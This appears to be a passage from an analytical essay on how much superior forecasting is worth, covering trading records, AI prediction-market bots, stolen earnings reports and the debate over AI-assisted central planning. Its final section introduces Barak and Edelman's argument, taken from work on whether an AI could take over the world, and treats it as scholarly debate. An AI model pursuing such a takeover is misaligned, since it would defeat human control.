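Other researchers dispute this interpretation. *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev, 2025) shows that informed traders who are uncertain enough about the amount of uninformed trading can earn more by competing than by colluding, because colluding traders cut their orders too sharply when they fear a large price impact. High profits in a simulation therefore do not prove collusion. *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), by the risk manager Aaron Brown, objects to the word "collusion" because collusion requires an agreement. That is a fair point about law and blame, but investors who get worse prices lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

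### The financial singularity

If AI forecasters became good, cheap and common, prices might eventually become so accurate that nobody could beat the market. The economist Robert Shiller (2015), in *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?*, calls this the financial singularity and doubts that it will arrive. He finds the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox less compelling if computers make all the investment decisions, since even a tiny profit might be enough to keep them running, and he doesn't base his doubt on it.

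He objects that real markets are nowhere near perfect. Writing soon after a crash in Chinese shares, he described hordes of people trading on hunches and superstition. He thinks stories about new eras or coming depressions move prices, and that sensible investors must consider other people's crazy theories. He expected human judgment, good and bad, to keep driving markets for the rest of our lives.

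Shiller's argument is stronger as a description of 2015 than as a forecast. People with crazy theories affect prices only while they control how money is invested, and they could hand that control to an index fund or an AI. In Kyle's model, that would reduce σᵤ and therefore the informed trader's profit. Neither would fall to zero, because people would still sell shares for reasons unrelated to the shares' value, such as paying for a house.

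## What have traders with unusual foresight earned?

Traders with unusual foresight have earned from almost nothing to more than $100 billion, and accuracy explains little of the difference. Students who saw the next day's newspaper barely broke even, while the most profitable fund on record was reportedly right on only 50.75% of its trades. Earnings depended more on whether traders knew which way prices would move and how many times they could use that knowledge before it stopped being profitable.

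### Tomorrow's newspaper

Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes an experiment that the investment firm ran in November 2023 with 118 young people trained in finance. Each started with $50 and saw 15 front pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, one per year from 2008 to 2022, with anything that gave away market prices blacked out. For each page, players could bet on or against American shares and 30-year government bonds at the closing prices from the day before the news. Their bets closed at the end of the day the news broke. They could borrow to make each bet up to 50 times their own money. Two-thirds of the days had a jobs report or a Federal Reserve announcement, and all the days came from the more volatile half of trading days.

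| Players | Bets in the right direction | Result | Went bust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 118 finance students and graduates | 51.5% | Average gain of 3.2% | 16% |
| About 1,500 people playing online for fun | Not given | Median loss of about 30% | 36% |
| Five veteran traders | 63% | Average gain of 130% | None |
| Six online players who had learned the price moves | 100% | 70,575 times their stake | None |

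The students were right on 56% of their bond bets and 48% of their share bets, but they bet on shares more often. They also bet far too much, holding positions worth more than 20 times their money on about 30% of the days they traded, and they did not bet more when they were more likely to be right.

Elm Wealth attributes most of the gap between the students and the veterans to the size of their bets. But by its own calculations, if the students had borrowed a steady and much smaller amount, roughly what the Kelly rule recommends, their average gain would still have been only 10%, although none would have gone bust. The veterans also seem to have known which forecasts to trust, since they skipped about a third of the bets and staked a lot on a few. The students lacked this skill, which is close to what a calibration score measures.

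Even a perfect report of tomorrow's events leaves a trader guessing about prices, because prices already include what people expect. A strong jobs report can push shares down if traders expected a stronger one, or if it makes them fear higher interest rates. The six players at the bottom of the table had solved this problem by replaying the online game until they knew what shares and bonds did each day. They then bet the maximum every time and more than doubled their money per day, which would have turned $50 into $3.5 million in 15 days. They read the same front pages as everyone else, so the whole of their advantage came from knowing prices. (The game also let them trade any amount at the closing price without costs. In a real market, price impact would have stopped them long before the end.)

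The experiment is small. Everyone bet on the same 30 price moves, so a few surprising days could change everyone's results. One of the five veterans ended with 5.6 times their starting money, while the other four gained about 48% on average. The veterans had probably also worked in the markets during many of these years and may have remembered some of the days. A $100 cap on the students' winnings, which a fifth of them reached, lowered their average.

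Elm Wealth thinks the results broadly support a claim by the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb that an investor who got the news a day early would go bust within a year. The veterans' gains are a fairly good reason to doubt that, at least for people who know how to bet. The firm also estimates that an ordinary investor who could use the 15 front pages to predict the market's direction 60% of the time should pay up to 21% of their wealth for them, which is a lot but far from a fortune.

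### Stolen earnings reports

American companies usually publish their quarterly earnings after the stock market closes, but they send the text to a newswire company several hours earlier. From 2010 to 2015, Russian and Ukrainian hackers broke into the three largest newswires and sold the unpublished reports to traders, some of whom sent the hackers lists of the companies whose reports they wanted.

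One of the trades appears in *Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (2026), lecture slides by the finance researchers Pat Akey, Vincent Grégoire and Charles Martineau. On 17 October 2013, the traders bet on Align Technology while its shares sold for about $43 to $46. The company reported earnings that evening, and the shares closed the next day at $57.98.

Most reports were much harder to use. Research by Chloe Xie of Stanford, described in Matt Levine's Bloomberg column *Knowing the Future Isn't That Helpful* (2019), found that the traders used 1,029, or about 9%, of the roughly 11,000 earnings reports she could match to the days on which they traded. They were 40% more likely to trade when a company's earnings and revenue had both beaten expectations or both missed them, since mixed results could send the shares either way. They also avoided companies that analysts disagreed about, because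 it was less clear what the market expected. *Price revelation from insider trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2022) found that the traders considered the wording of a report as well as its figures.

Even with this care, the traders were far from perfect. According to Levine, the SEC, the American market regulator, alleged a success rate of 77% in its case against some of them. The shares they chose moved by 5.15% on average, while the fifth of shares with the most extreme moves, up or down, moved by 11.3%. Xie (2020), *The signal quality of earnings announcements*, found that only 31% of the trades were in that extreme fifth, compared with the 20% expected from picking reports at random. Xie takes this as evidence that an earnings report is a noisy guide to the next day's price, even for someone who has read it in advance. But the traders also had other reasons to pass up some of the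 largest moves, such as difficulty buying and selling the shares.

The traders together made more than $100 million, or about $100,000 for each report they are known to have used. The true total is probably higher, because the authorities believed they had found only a fraction of the money. That is still modest for five years of reading thousands of companies' results before anyone else. The traders had only a few hours to act each time, and most were private individuals using personal accounts, according to Akey and colleagues' 2019 draft. A large hedge fund with the same reports could have bet much more, though its trades would also have moved prices further.

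Their trading already moved prices noticeably. Akey and colleagues compared companies whose newswire the hackers had broken into with companies whose newswire was secure at the time. At the exposed companies, about 15% of the earnings news was in the share price before its release, an average that includes the many reports the traders ignored. In the cases the SEC used in court, the figure was as high as 50%, the point at which Kyle's lone informed trader would stop buying. The match may be a coincidence, because the SEC probably chose cases in which the effect was unusually clear.

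Market makers also reacted by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which made every trade more expensive. The 2019 draft has some evidence that professional traders noticed the unusual buying or selling and joined in. The SEC and the brokerage industry's regulator wrote programs to look for suspicious price movements before announcements, which helped to identify the group. An AI that legally predicted earnings with the same accuracy would cause much the same unusual trading and price movements, so it could expect more expensive trades, imitators and questions from regulators.

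### Good forecasts and poor portfolios

The newswire traders knew events but had to guess prices. Some contests ask people to forecast prices directly, but good forecasts of this kind don't reliably produce good returns either. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports on a year-long contest with $300,000 in prizes, covering 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares.

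Every four weeks, each team gave the probability that each asset's return would be in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on. It also submitted a portfolio, which the organisers scored by dividing its return by its volatility. The benchmark for the forecasts gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth, and the benchmark for the portfolios bought equal amounts of all 100 assets.

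Of the 163 teams that took part from the beginning, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark and 47 beat the investment benchmark. Eleven beat both, about as many as we would expect if the two skills were unrelated (38 × 47 / 163 = 10.96). Among teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04.

One likely reason is that a team could get a good forecasting score without knowing which way any price would go. Volatile shares end up in the top or bottom fifth more often than stable ones, so a team that gave both extremes a higher probability would beat the benchmark. But knowing that a share is volatile isn't enough to decide whether to buy it. This may also explain why three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all 12 rounds, but no team beat the investment benchmark in every round.

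The contest is only weak evidence that forecasting skill doesn't pay. None of the 11 teams that beat both benchmarks improved on the forecasting benchmark by more than 2.2%, and returns are so erratic that an edge this small could easily go unnoticed for a year. Many teams also lost interest, with only 26 sending in new entries for every round and 39 submitting only once. Makridakis and colleagues say they would need a much longer contest to separate skill from luck.

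### The Medallion fund

The best evidence that a small edge can earn a great deal comes from Renaissance Technologies, the mathematician Jim Simons's company. Its Medallion fund averaged returns of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, according to Whyte's *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (2020). The journalist Gregory Zuckerman, quoted in Livewire Markets' *How Warren Buffett has trounced “the world’s greatest hedge fund manager”*, puts the return after fees at 39% a year and the total trading gains at more than $100 billion.

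Luck can't plausibly explain 31 winning years in a row. If each year had been a coin flip, the chance of such a streak would be about one in two billion, and there have been far fewer than two billion hedge funds.

Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, tested another explanation, that the fund was being paid for taking ordinary market risks, and found that it didn't account for the returns. He also calculated what $100 would have grown to over the 31 years if an investor could have left all the profits in.

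| Investment, 1988–2018 | Value of $100 at the end |
| --- | --- |
| The American stock market | $1,910 |
| Shares or Treasury bills, whichever would do better each month | $331,288 |
| Medallion, before fees | $398,723,873 |

The investor in the second row has perfect foresight about only one question, which comes up 372 times. Medallion earned about 1,200 times as much, although it was reportedly wrong on 49.25% of its trades.

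Medallion could earn steady returns from a small edge because it made millions of trades. If a trader wins 50.75% of the time, and wins and losses are the same size, the chance of being behind is about 40% after 100 independent trades, about 7% after 10,000, and practically zero after a million. Medallion's trades can't all have been independent, since many shares move together, but it held thousands of positions at once and usually kept them for no more than a week or two. Its steady returns made lenders willing to provide plenty of cheap credit, which Zuckerman calls an overlooked reason for the fund's success. Borrowing can turn a small gain per trade into a large return on the fund's own capital.

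Cornell was not convinced by any of the explanations he considered, and thought that even superior trading skill could barely account for the returns. Campbell Harvey, another finance professor, suggested that Renaissance must have kept its trading costs very low, and that its methods stayed secret because its staff rarely left. A hedge fund consultant told Whyte that Cornell was making the wrong comparison. The consultant saw Medallion as a technology business, more like a high-speed trading firm than an investment fund. Such a business needs relatively little capital, so its return on capital can be enormous even if it could not earn the same return on more.

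This last explanation fits what Renaissance did with the profits. Medallion has been closed to outside money since 1993. From 2010 to 2018 it earned more than 29% a year after fees, but it stayed at about $10 billion because Renaissance paid out the gains. At 66% a year, $10 billion would have grown to about $1.6 trillion in a decade. Renaissance evidently thought that extra money would earn much less. Cornell's figure of nearly $400 million is an illustration, because no investor could have kept compounding at that rate. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, also warn that it is difficult to judge a fund's performance by compounded returns.

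Renaissance runs other funds that accept outside investors, and their results are ordinary. In 2018, when Medallion gained 76%, the two public funds gained 8.5% and 3.2%. News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026) reports that the larger one was up 4.5% for 2026 by the end of July, after losing money in the first half of the year. Even with its data and expertise, Renaissance apparently can't repeat Medallion's performance for its customers. The public funds follow different strategies, so the comparison isn't a clean test of how much money Medallion's strategy can handle. But if that strategy worked with much larger sums, Renaissance would have had a strong reason to use it in the public funds too.

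Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway seems to have met a similar limit more slowly. Makridakis and colleagues calculate that it beat the American stock market by more than 15 percentage points a year from 1965 to 2002, but did no better than the market over the next 20 years. They suggest that it lost its advantage because imitators had learned Buffett's methods and the portfolio had become very large. Both explanations are plausible, though how much each contributed is hard to tell.

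### Knowing the price a few microseconds early

High-speed trading firms come closer than anyone else to knowing future prices. When they race to trade on outdated quotes, their forecasts are nearly certain but extend only a few millionths of a second ahead.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimated what these races are worth. Ordinary market records show only the winner's trade, so they used 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, which included the losers' failed attempts. The messages covered 43 days in 2015. For a large British share, a race happened about once a minute. The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses.

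The races were worth about $5 billion a year when scaled up to the world's stock markets. Different assumptions gave figures from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, and the estimate relies heavily on nine weeks of trading on one exchange. Even the highest figure is small compared with the markets the firms trade in, and it covers all the firms' earnings before they pay for equipment. Medallion alone earned about as much, with a 66% return on $10 billion, using forecasts that were much less certain but lasted longer.

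### AI forecasters with money at stake

Several AI forecasters have now traded with real money, mostly on prediction markets. The most striking result is from a developer of Preseen, the startup whose bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. He turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, according to the Hindustan Times. His return, the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, was about 55,000-fold, so his money doubled roughly every two weeks on average.

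Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten why an AI might profit from mispriced markets without forecasting better than the best people. A skilled human trader may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out the right probability, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can repeat this process on hundreds of markets a week.

Alexander asked the developer whether he could do it again, which would have taken him from $2 million to more than $100 billion. The developer said no, because Kalshi has only so much easy money, his AI had already taken it, and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left. His money compounded at an extraordinary rate until the size of the market limited him at about $2 million, compared with Medallion's limit of $10 billion.

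FutureSearch, the rival startup, has had more modest results. Its $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi gained 6% between June and September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. Its stock trading looks better. Alexander heard that the company was beating the market by 25% with a portfolio of bets for and against different shares, which should make money whether the market rises or falls. Dan Schwarz, its chief executive, told The Transcript Desk that FutureSearch had published a ranking of shares in August 2025 and the resulting portfolio looked extremely good ten months later.

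Schwarz is nonetheless cautious about judging forecasting skill by trading profits. He said FutureSearch's own profits had fluctuated wildly because it had made only a few hundred trades on prediction markets. He also thinks that most of the AIs making money on the prediction market Polymarket don't predict the future any better than people do, and that they profit instead by acting as market makers, trading on differences between related prices, or reacting to news before others can.

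Large funds have also begun to let AI make investment decisions. Bridgewater, one of the world's biggest hedge fund firms, has a fund of more than $5 billion that relies mainly on machine learning. According to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026), that fund gained 11% in 2025, while Bridgewater's main fund gained 34%. One year is too short to show which fund is better, and the AI systems of 2025 were weaker forecasters than those of late 2026. Still, managing $5 billion is a much more demanding test than managing $35, and the machine-learning fund's return that year was unremarkable.

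### Luck, borrowing and secrecy

We hear about the developer's $35 because it became $1.94 million. At fair odds, no betting strategy gives more than about a one-in-55,000 chance of such a gain, but if a million people each tried it with $35, as many as 18 could succeed by luck. The number of separate bets would be better evidence of skill than the size of the gain, because 16 double-or-nothing wins in a row are enough to reach $1.94 million, while hundreds of small wins are very hard to get by chance. Alexander's account of how these AIs trade suggests many small wins. Preseen's bot also beat all the human entrants in a Metaculus contest about financial markets, so skill is probably a large part of the explanation.

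FutureSearch's results are easier to get by luck. If someone with no skill split $100,000 equally among 100 unrelated bets at even odds, the total would typically end up 10% above or below where it started, so a gain of 6% would mean very little. A lead of 25 percentage points over the stock market is more impressive, but luck could produce that too. If 20 companies ran portfolios like this without any skill, and each portfolio's result typically varied by 15 percentage points a year, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one finished the year 25 points ahead, and people would mostly hear about the companies that did.

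A good record can also hide a large risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner became well known for a 2024 essay that forecast very rapid progress in AI, and he started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, to invest on that basis. AI did progress faster than most people expected, and the fund grew to $45 billion. It then lost 67% in July 2026. News Anyway reports that shares in chip companies had fallen and that the fund had borrowed heavily, with leverage reportedly reaching 400%. If that means its holdings were worth four times its own money, a 25% fall in their value would have wiped it out. The fund had to sell most of its shares to repay its lenders, and Citadel, another hedge fund company, bought a portfolio from it at a discount.

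Aschenbrenner seems to have been right about the technology, just as some of the students were right about the news. But he also needed share prices to reflect his forecast before his lenders wanted their money back. A month earlier, his record would have looked like strong evidence that foresight is profitable.

Secrecy biases the public record in the other direction. Schwarz has spoken to several hedge funds about forecasting and learned very little about what they do. If one of them had discovered how to make a lot of money from AI forecasts, he doubts outsiders would find out. Medallion's yearly returns became public only when Zuckerman published his book in 2019, after the fund had been making money for 31 years.

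## Could a superior forecaster plan an economy?

Superior forecasting earns limited profits in trading, but it might be worth more to a planner, who could use it to decide what farms and factories should make. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether anyone could plan a whole economy this way. The dispute, known as the socialist calculation debate, is largely about what a planner can know in advance.

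### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that a planner who abolished the market for capital goods, such as steel and machines, could not compare different ways of using them. One of his examples was a new railway, which would save labour on transport but use up steel and labour that could make something else. A private company can compare the savings and costs in money. If the state owns all the capital goods, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices and the planner can't tell whether the railway is worth building.

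In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planner could find prices by trial and error. In Lange's version, as Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) describe it in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, a planning board announces a price for each input and tells managers to produce as cheaply as they can at those prices. If managers ask for more steel than there is, the board raises the price, and if steel piles up, it lowers the price. The board only reacts to shortages and surpluses, so it doesn't have to forecast anything.

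Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that nobody could gather the necessary knowledge in one place. Much of it is local and soon out of date, such as a shipper's knowledge of which ships are about to sail half empty. Some of it is skill that people can't put into words. In a market they don't need to, because people can respond to prices instead. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

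A superior forecaster could improve Lange's scheme by predicting the right prices and skipping most of the trial and error. This would be a real gain, because factories act on the wrong prices while the planning board is still searching for the right ones. Cottrell and Cockshott, who favour planning, worry that the resulting shortages could spread from one industry to the next.

A planner faces four obstacles: gathering the data, computing the plan, getting honest reports from people with reasons to lie, and obtaining knowledge that exists only because people compete to discover it. Better prediction can fill many gaps in the data and expose some of the lies. Computing the plan depends more on computers and algorithms than on foresight. Competitive discovery is the hardest of the four to replace.

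### A plan with two goods

Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of steel to make ploughs and stoves. A plough takes 2 tonnes and the planner values it at 10 points. A stove takes 1 tonne and is worth 4. Farmers can use no more than 30 ploughs. If *p* is the number of ploughs and *s* the number of stoves, the planner has to

maximise 10*p* + 4*s*, with 2*p* + *s* ≤ 100 and *p* ≤ 30

Problems of this form are called linear programs, and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered their use in planning. A tonne of steel is worth 5 points when made into ploughs and 4 when made into stoves, so the planner makes all 30 ploughs and uses the remaining 40 tonnes to make 40 stoves, for a total value of 460 points.

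With one more tonne of steel, the planner could make one more stove, which is worth 4. The *shadow price* of steel is therefore 4, the amount by which the total would rise if the planner had one more unit. It serves the purpose that Mises thought only a market price could serve.

| Product | Steel needed | Value | Cost of the steel at 4 a tonne | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plough | 2 tonnes | 10 | 8 | Make all 30 |
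| Stove | 1 tonne | 4 | 4 | Make 40 with what is left |
| Gate (a new proposal) | 3 tonnes | 11 | 12 | Reject |

An engineer can reject the gate knowing only steel's shadow price, but that price depends on the whole plan. If farmers could use unlimited ploughs, an extra tonne of steel would make half a plough and be worth 5. Steel's shadow price is therefore a conditional forecast of how much the economy would gain from a little more steel.

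Lange's board would find the same price by experiment. At 3 points a tonne, factories would try to make more stoves than the steel allows. At 5, they would make none and leave 40 tonnes unused. At exactly 4, stove makers break even whether they make 10 stoves or 40, so the board would also have to tell them how many to make. (This problem is less serious when costs rise gradually with output, as they often do.)

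The calculation assumes that a plough is worth 10 and a stove 4. A planner who sells consumer goods for whatever people will pay can estimate such values from sales, which is roughly what Lange proposed. For other choices, the planner has no sales data. Gmeiner and Harper's 2020 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, gives the example of a very expensive cancer drug that extends a dying patient's life by two or three months. A forecaster can predict what else the money would achieve, but somebody still has to decide which result matters more.

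### The cost of computing a plan

A real plan would cover millions of products. Cottrell and Cockshott assumed 10 million, about the number in the Soviet economy, and asked how long it would take to calculate how much of each the economy must make to deliver a given list of final goods. The calculation is complicated because many products are used to make other products. Cars need steel, steelworks need coal, and coal mines need steel.

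They timed three methods on a supercomputer from the mid-1980s, where *n* is the number of products.

| Method | Number of steps | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solve the full table of inputs exactly | *n*³ | 1.5 million years |
| Start with a guess and improve it 20 times | 20*n*² | 3 years |
| The same, but skip the blanks in the table | 20 × 100 × *n* | 17 minutes |

The last method is so much faster because most products aren't used directly to make most others. If each product has about 100 direct inputs, nearly all of the table is blank. Soviet planners' first model of this kind, in 1960, covered only 157 products.

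Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, came to a much gloomier conclusion about a harder problem. Cottrell and Cockshott's calculation can show that 30 ploughs and 40 stoves need 100 tonnes of steel, but not whether 30 ploughs and 40 stoves is the best use of that steel. To find that out, the planner has to solve the linear program. For *n* variables, *m* constraints and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee Shalizi cites is a number of steps proportional to

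(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε)

If *m* grows in step with *n*, computing time grows as *n*^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Shalizi generously assumed that a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second. A coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations there would be 12 billion variables, and the calculation would take about a thousand years.

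Settling for a rougher plan hardly helps, because the amount of computation depends on the permitted error only through its logarithm. Calculating only the shadow prices and leaving the rest to managers hardly helps either, since as far as anyone knew this was just as hard as calculating the full plan.

The estimate of a thousand years now looks too pessimistic. In 2019 the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose running time grows roughly as *n*^2.4. If it could solve the smaller problem in one second, it would solve the larger one in about six months, although its overheads make it impractical. Even with the older method, a data centre a million times as powerful as Shalizi's desktop would need about nine hours if it could divide the work perfectly, which is hard with this kind of calculation. Shalizi's formula also gives an upper limit for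 the worst case, and real economies may be easier, as the blanks in Cottrell and Cockshott's table suggest.

Fixed costs are a harder problem. Suppose nobody can make even one stove without first building a foundry. The planner has to decide whether to build it, and can't build half a foundry to see if it helps. Fifty such yes-or-no decisions allow about a quadrillion combinations, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. Companies solve problems like this every day by accepting a good answer instead of the best one, and a planner could do the same. Markets don't find the best combination either. So the difficulty of the computation alone is not a good reason to think planning is impossible.

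Shalizi also considers splitting the problem into smaller ones and giving each to a separate computer, which would take account of the others through prices and quantities. He points out that each computer would then be much like a firm, and the result would be a market economy.

### Gathering facts and getting honest answers

Data are much easier to gather than in Hayek's time. Shop tills record every sale, and phones record where people go. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can also capture skills that people can't describe, by learning from records of experts at work. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but executives at Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from sales data.

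A good forecaster can fill in missing data, for example by estimating a factory's output from its electricity use. But Gmeiner and Harper point out that each of a planner's decisions produces new data for the next one, so a mistake about one input can affect every product made from it. Firms make such mistakes too, but each firm's mistake affects a smaller part of the economy.

In the early 1970s, Chile's Cybersyn project tried to collect production data for the whole economy. According to *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), an article from the free-market foundation FEE, factories were to send figures over a central network to planners in an operations room full of screens. The project ended after the military coup of 1973, too soon to show whether it could have guided the economy.

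People may also send the planner false figures, but better prediction limits how much they can lie without being caught. A manager who can make 100 tonnes may report a capacity of 80 to get an easy target. If the planner can estimate the capacity to within 5 tonnes, a claim of 80 is obviously false, though a claim of 95 is not.

Better forecasting doesn't remove managers' reason to lie to the planner, and it can make matters worse. If the planner sets next year's target from this year's output, a manager who produces 100 tonnes will have to produce 100 again. The manager can avoid this by producing only 80, and every figure the planner receives will still be true. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it is another case of people changing their behaviour in response to a policy. A planner that learns quickly from past output gives managers a stronger reason to hold back. In a competitive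 market, a factory that hid a fifth of its capacity would lose sales to its rivals.

The planner could reward honesty, for instance by letting managers keep part of what they produce above the target and promising not to raise the target later. But the planner then gives up some of the output, and managers have to believe the promise.

### Knowledge that comes from competing

Some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist yet. Firms find the cheapest way to make something by trying different methods, and customers often don't know what they want until they see it at a price. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023), Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argue that computation can't replace this process of competitive discovery. They say that anyone who assumes perfect knowledge and static conditions has solved the problem "by hypothesis" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Will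 AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible*, 2023).

Competitive discovery is very wasteful. Gmeiner and Harper report that about 40% of new consumer products fail, and that only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 survived for five years. They think markets do better than past planners because losses soon force people to abandon what isn't working. A superior forecaster could presumably avoid many of the failures, which may be the most valuable thing it could offer a planner. But it would still have to learn from somebody's experiments, because if it approved only the products it expected to succeed, it would never find out which of the rejected ones would have sold.

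A planner could pay for experiments too. Cottrell and Cockshott propose an "innovation budget", shared between several agencies so that an inventor turned down by one could try another. They also want planners to be able to close enterprises that fail. This is a good answer to the claim that only capitalists can innovate, but officials would have to back ideas that looked bad by their own forecasts and close failing factories in towns that depended on them.

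Gmeiner and Harper expect a complete plan to leave no room for entrepreneurs, because a system that looks for departures from the plan would detect a new business and stop it. A designer could easily avoid this by leaving part of the economy unplanned, though the plan would then no longer be complete. Gmeiner and Harper describe how China did this by letting firms sell on the open market once they had met the state's targets.

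Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, think Hayek's followers have been too quick to consider the debate won. They argue that planning with modern technology might discover knowledge as markets do, and that this question remains open to research. They are right that Hayek's argument doesn't prove planning impossible, but nobody has shown that planning can discover knowledge this way for a whole economy.

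### Does AI change the answer?

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, predicted that data and AI would let people find the market's "invisible hand" and that planning would grow over the next three decades. In 1967, Lange had similarly called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a more careful case for centralisation. They model a company whose headquarters or local managers can own its shops. Managers who own their shops have more reason to learn about local tastes, while headquarters can coordinate the shops it has time to consider. Suppose there are *N* shops and headquarters can consider *K* of them. Coordination multiplies the payoff from a manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated payoff that a manager could earn alone. If all the managers are alike, headquarters should own the shops whenever

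λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 shops and an α of 0.2, headquarters should take over if it can consider 50 shops and coordination multiplies the payoff by more than 2.4. If AI lets it consider all 100, a multiplier of just over 1.2 is enough. (Centralisation can still be better below these thresholds, because the formula gives a sufficient condition.)

The model gives a clear reason why better information processing could favour larger organisations, but it assumes that local knowledge can move to headquarters, which is the point Hayek disputed. Avi Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that the knowledge could also move the other way. An independent restaurant with AI could forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a chain does, so it would have less need to join one. Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about socialism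 from a model of one company.

Goldfarb's argument depends on how widely AI spreads. If every restaurant can rent a good forecaster, a central owner gains little from forecasting, although it can still coordinate the restaurants. The argument for centralisation is stronger if one organisation has a much better forecaster than everyone else, which is the scenario relevant to a decisive advantage.

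Most economists who have written about AI and state planning remain sceptical. Sinclair Davidson accepts that AI relaxes the limits on how much information people can process, but concludes that it doesn't make central planning viable. Pejković (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Central Economic Planning*, argues that it never will. "Never" is hard to defend when AI systems are improving this fast. If they could invent products, test them on customers and drop the failures, a planner who owned enough of them could do much of what entrepreneurs do now.

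AI will also make the economy harder to plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that machines may multiply the contingencies for other machines to consider. A system that could have planned the economy of 1983, with its 12 million products, might be unable to plan one in which millions of AI-run firms change their products every week.

### Planning inside large firms

Large companies already plan their internal operations without markets. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars viewing Earth through a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the view would be green, even in capitalist countries.

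Retailers were among the first to centralise decisions by computer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that in the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies forecast how many customers each shop would have and told the shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked all its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. This fits the idea that information technology favours large firms, but most of the rise came before modern AI, and retailers can grow for other reasons, such as cheaper imports.

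Better forecasting has brought useful but uneven gains. In 2020, Makridakis and his colleagues had thousands of teams forecast four weeks of Walmart's sales for 3,049 products in ten stores. The winner's error was 22% smaller than the best standard method's, averaged over everything from total sales down to individual products. For individual products in individual stores, it was only about 3% smaller. Hayek might have expected a smaller gain at this level, where local knowledge matters most, but the sales of a single item also depend heavily on chance.

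A 2019 study of Amazon by the economist Patrick Bajari and his colleagues also suggests diminishing returns. Amazon's forecasts for a product improved as the product's sales history grew, but by less and less. Data on more products in the same category generally didn't improve the forecasts. This is evidence against the idea that a forecaster automatically gains from planning more of the economy. Neither study measured profits, and both predate today's AI forecasters.

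These companies plan using prices they didn't set. Walmart can tell whether a new line of shirts is worth stocking because it knows what suppliers and rival shops charge and what its staff could earn elsewhere. Shalizi argues that firms can plan only because making money gives them a clear and narrow goal. The planner of a whole economy can't use that goal, because the economy has nobody to make money from.

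Even the largest platforms leave many decisions to other people. As Goldfarb points out, Amazon's marketplace provides payments and logistics to independent sellers, who choose what to sell. A seller with a bad idea bears most of the loss, and Amazon can see from the sales data which ideas worked.

In 1962 the economist Murray Rothbard extended Mises's argument to companies. A firm that bought every steelworks and every business that used steel would no longer have a market price for steel. It would have to calculate a shadow price from its divisions' reports, and their managers would have the same reasons to mislead it as Soviet managers had to mislead planners. But the firm could grow very large before reaching that point, because even a small outside market for steel would give it a price to check its calculations against.

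## Does better prediction win long contests with rivals?

A firm or government that plans well still has rivals, who make their own plans and change them when they see what it is doing. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that the longer such a contest lasts, the less advantage superior prediction gives. They were writing about whether an AI could take over the world, but their argument also applies to a company trying to dominate an economy. Rivals can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose.

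### The argument for diminishing returns

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering, hacking and marketing. They call goals in these fields short-term because people can judge a program or a bridge design on its own merits. A strategy to raise a company's value over the next decade is long-term in their sense, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. They expect AI to have a much smaller advantage in pursuing long-term goals.

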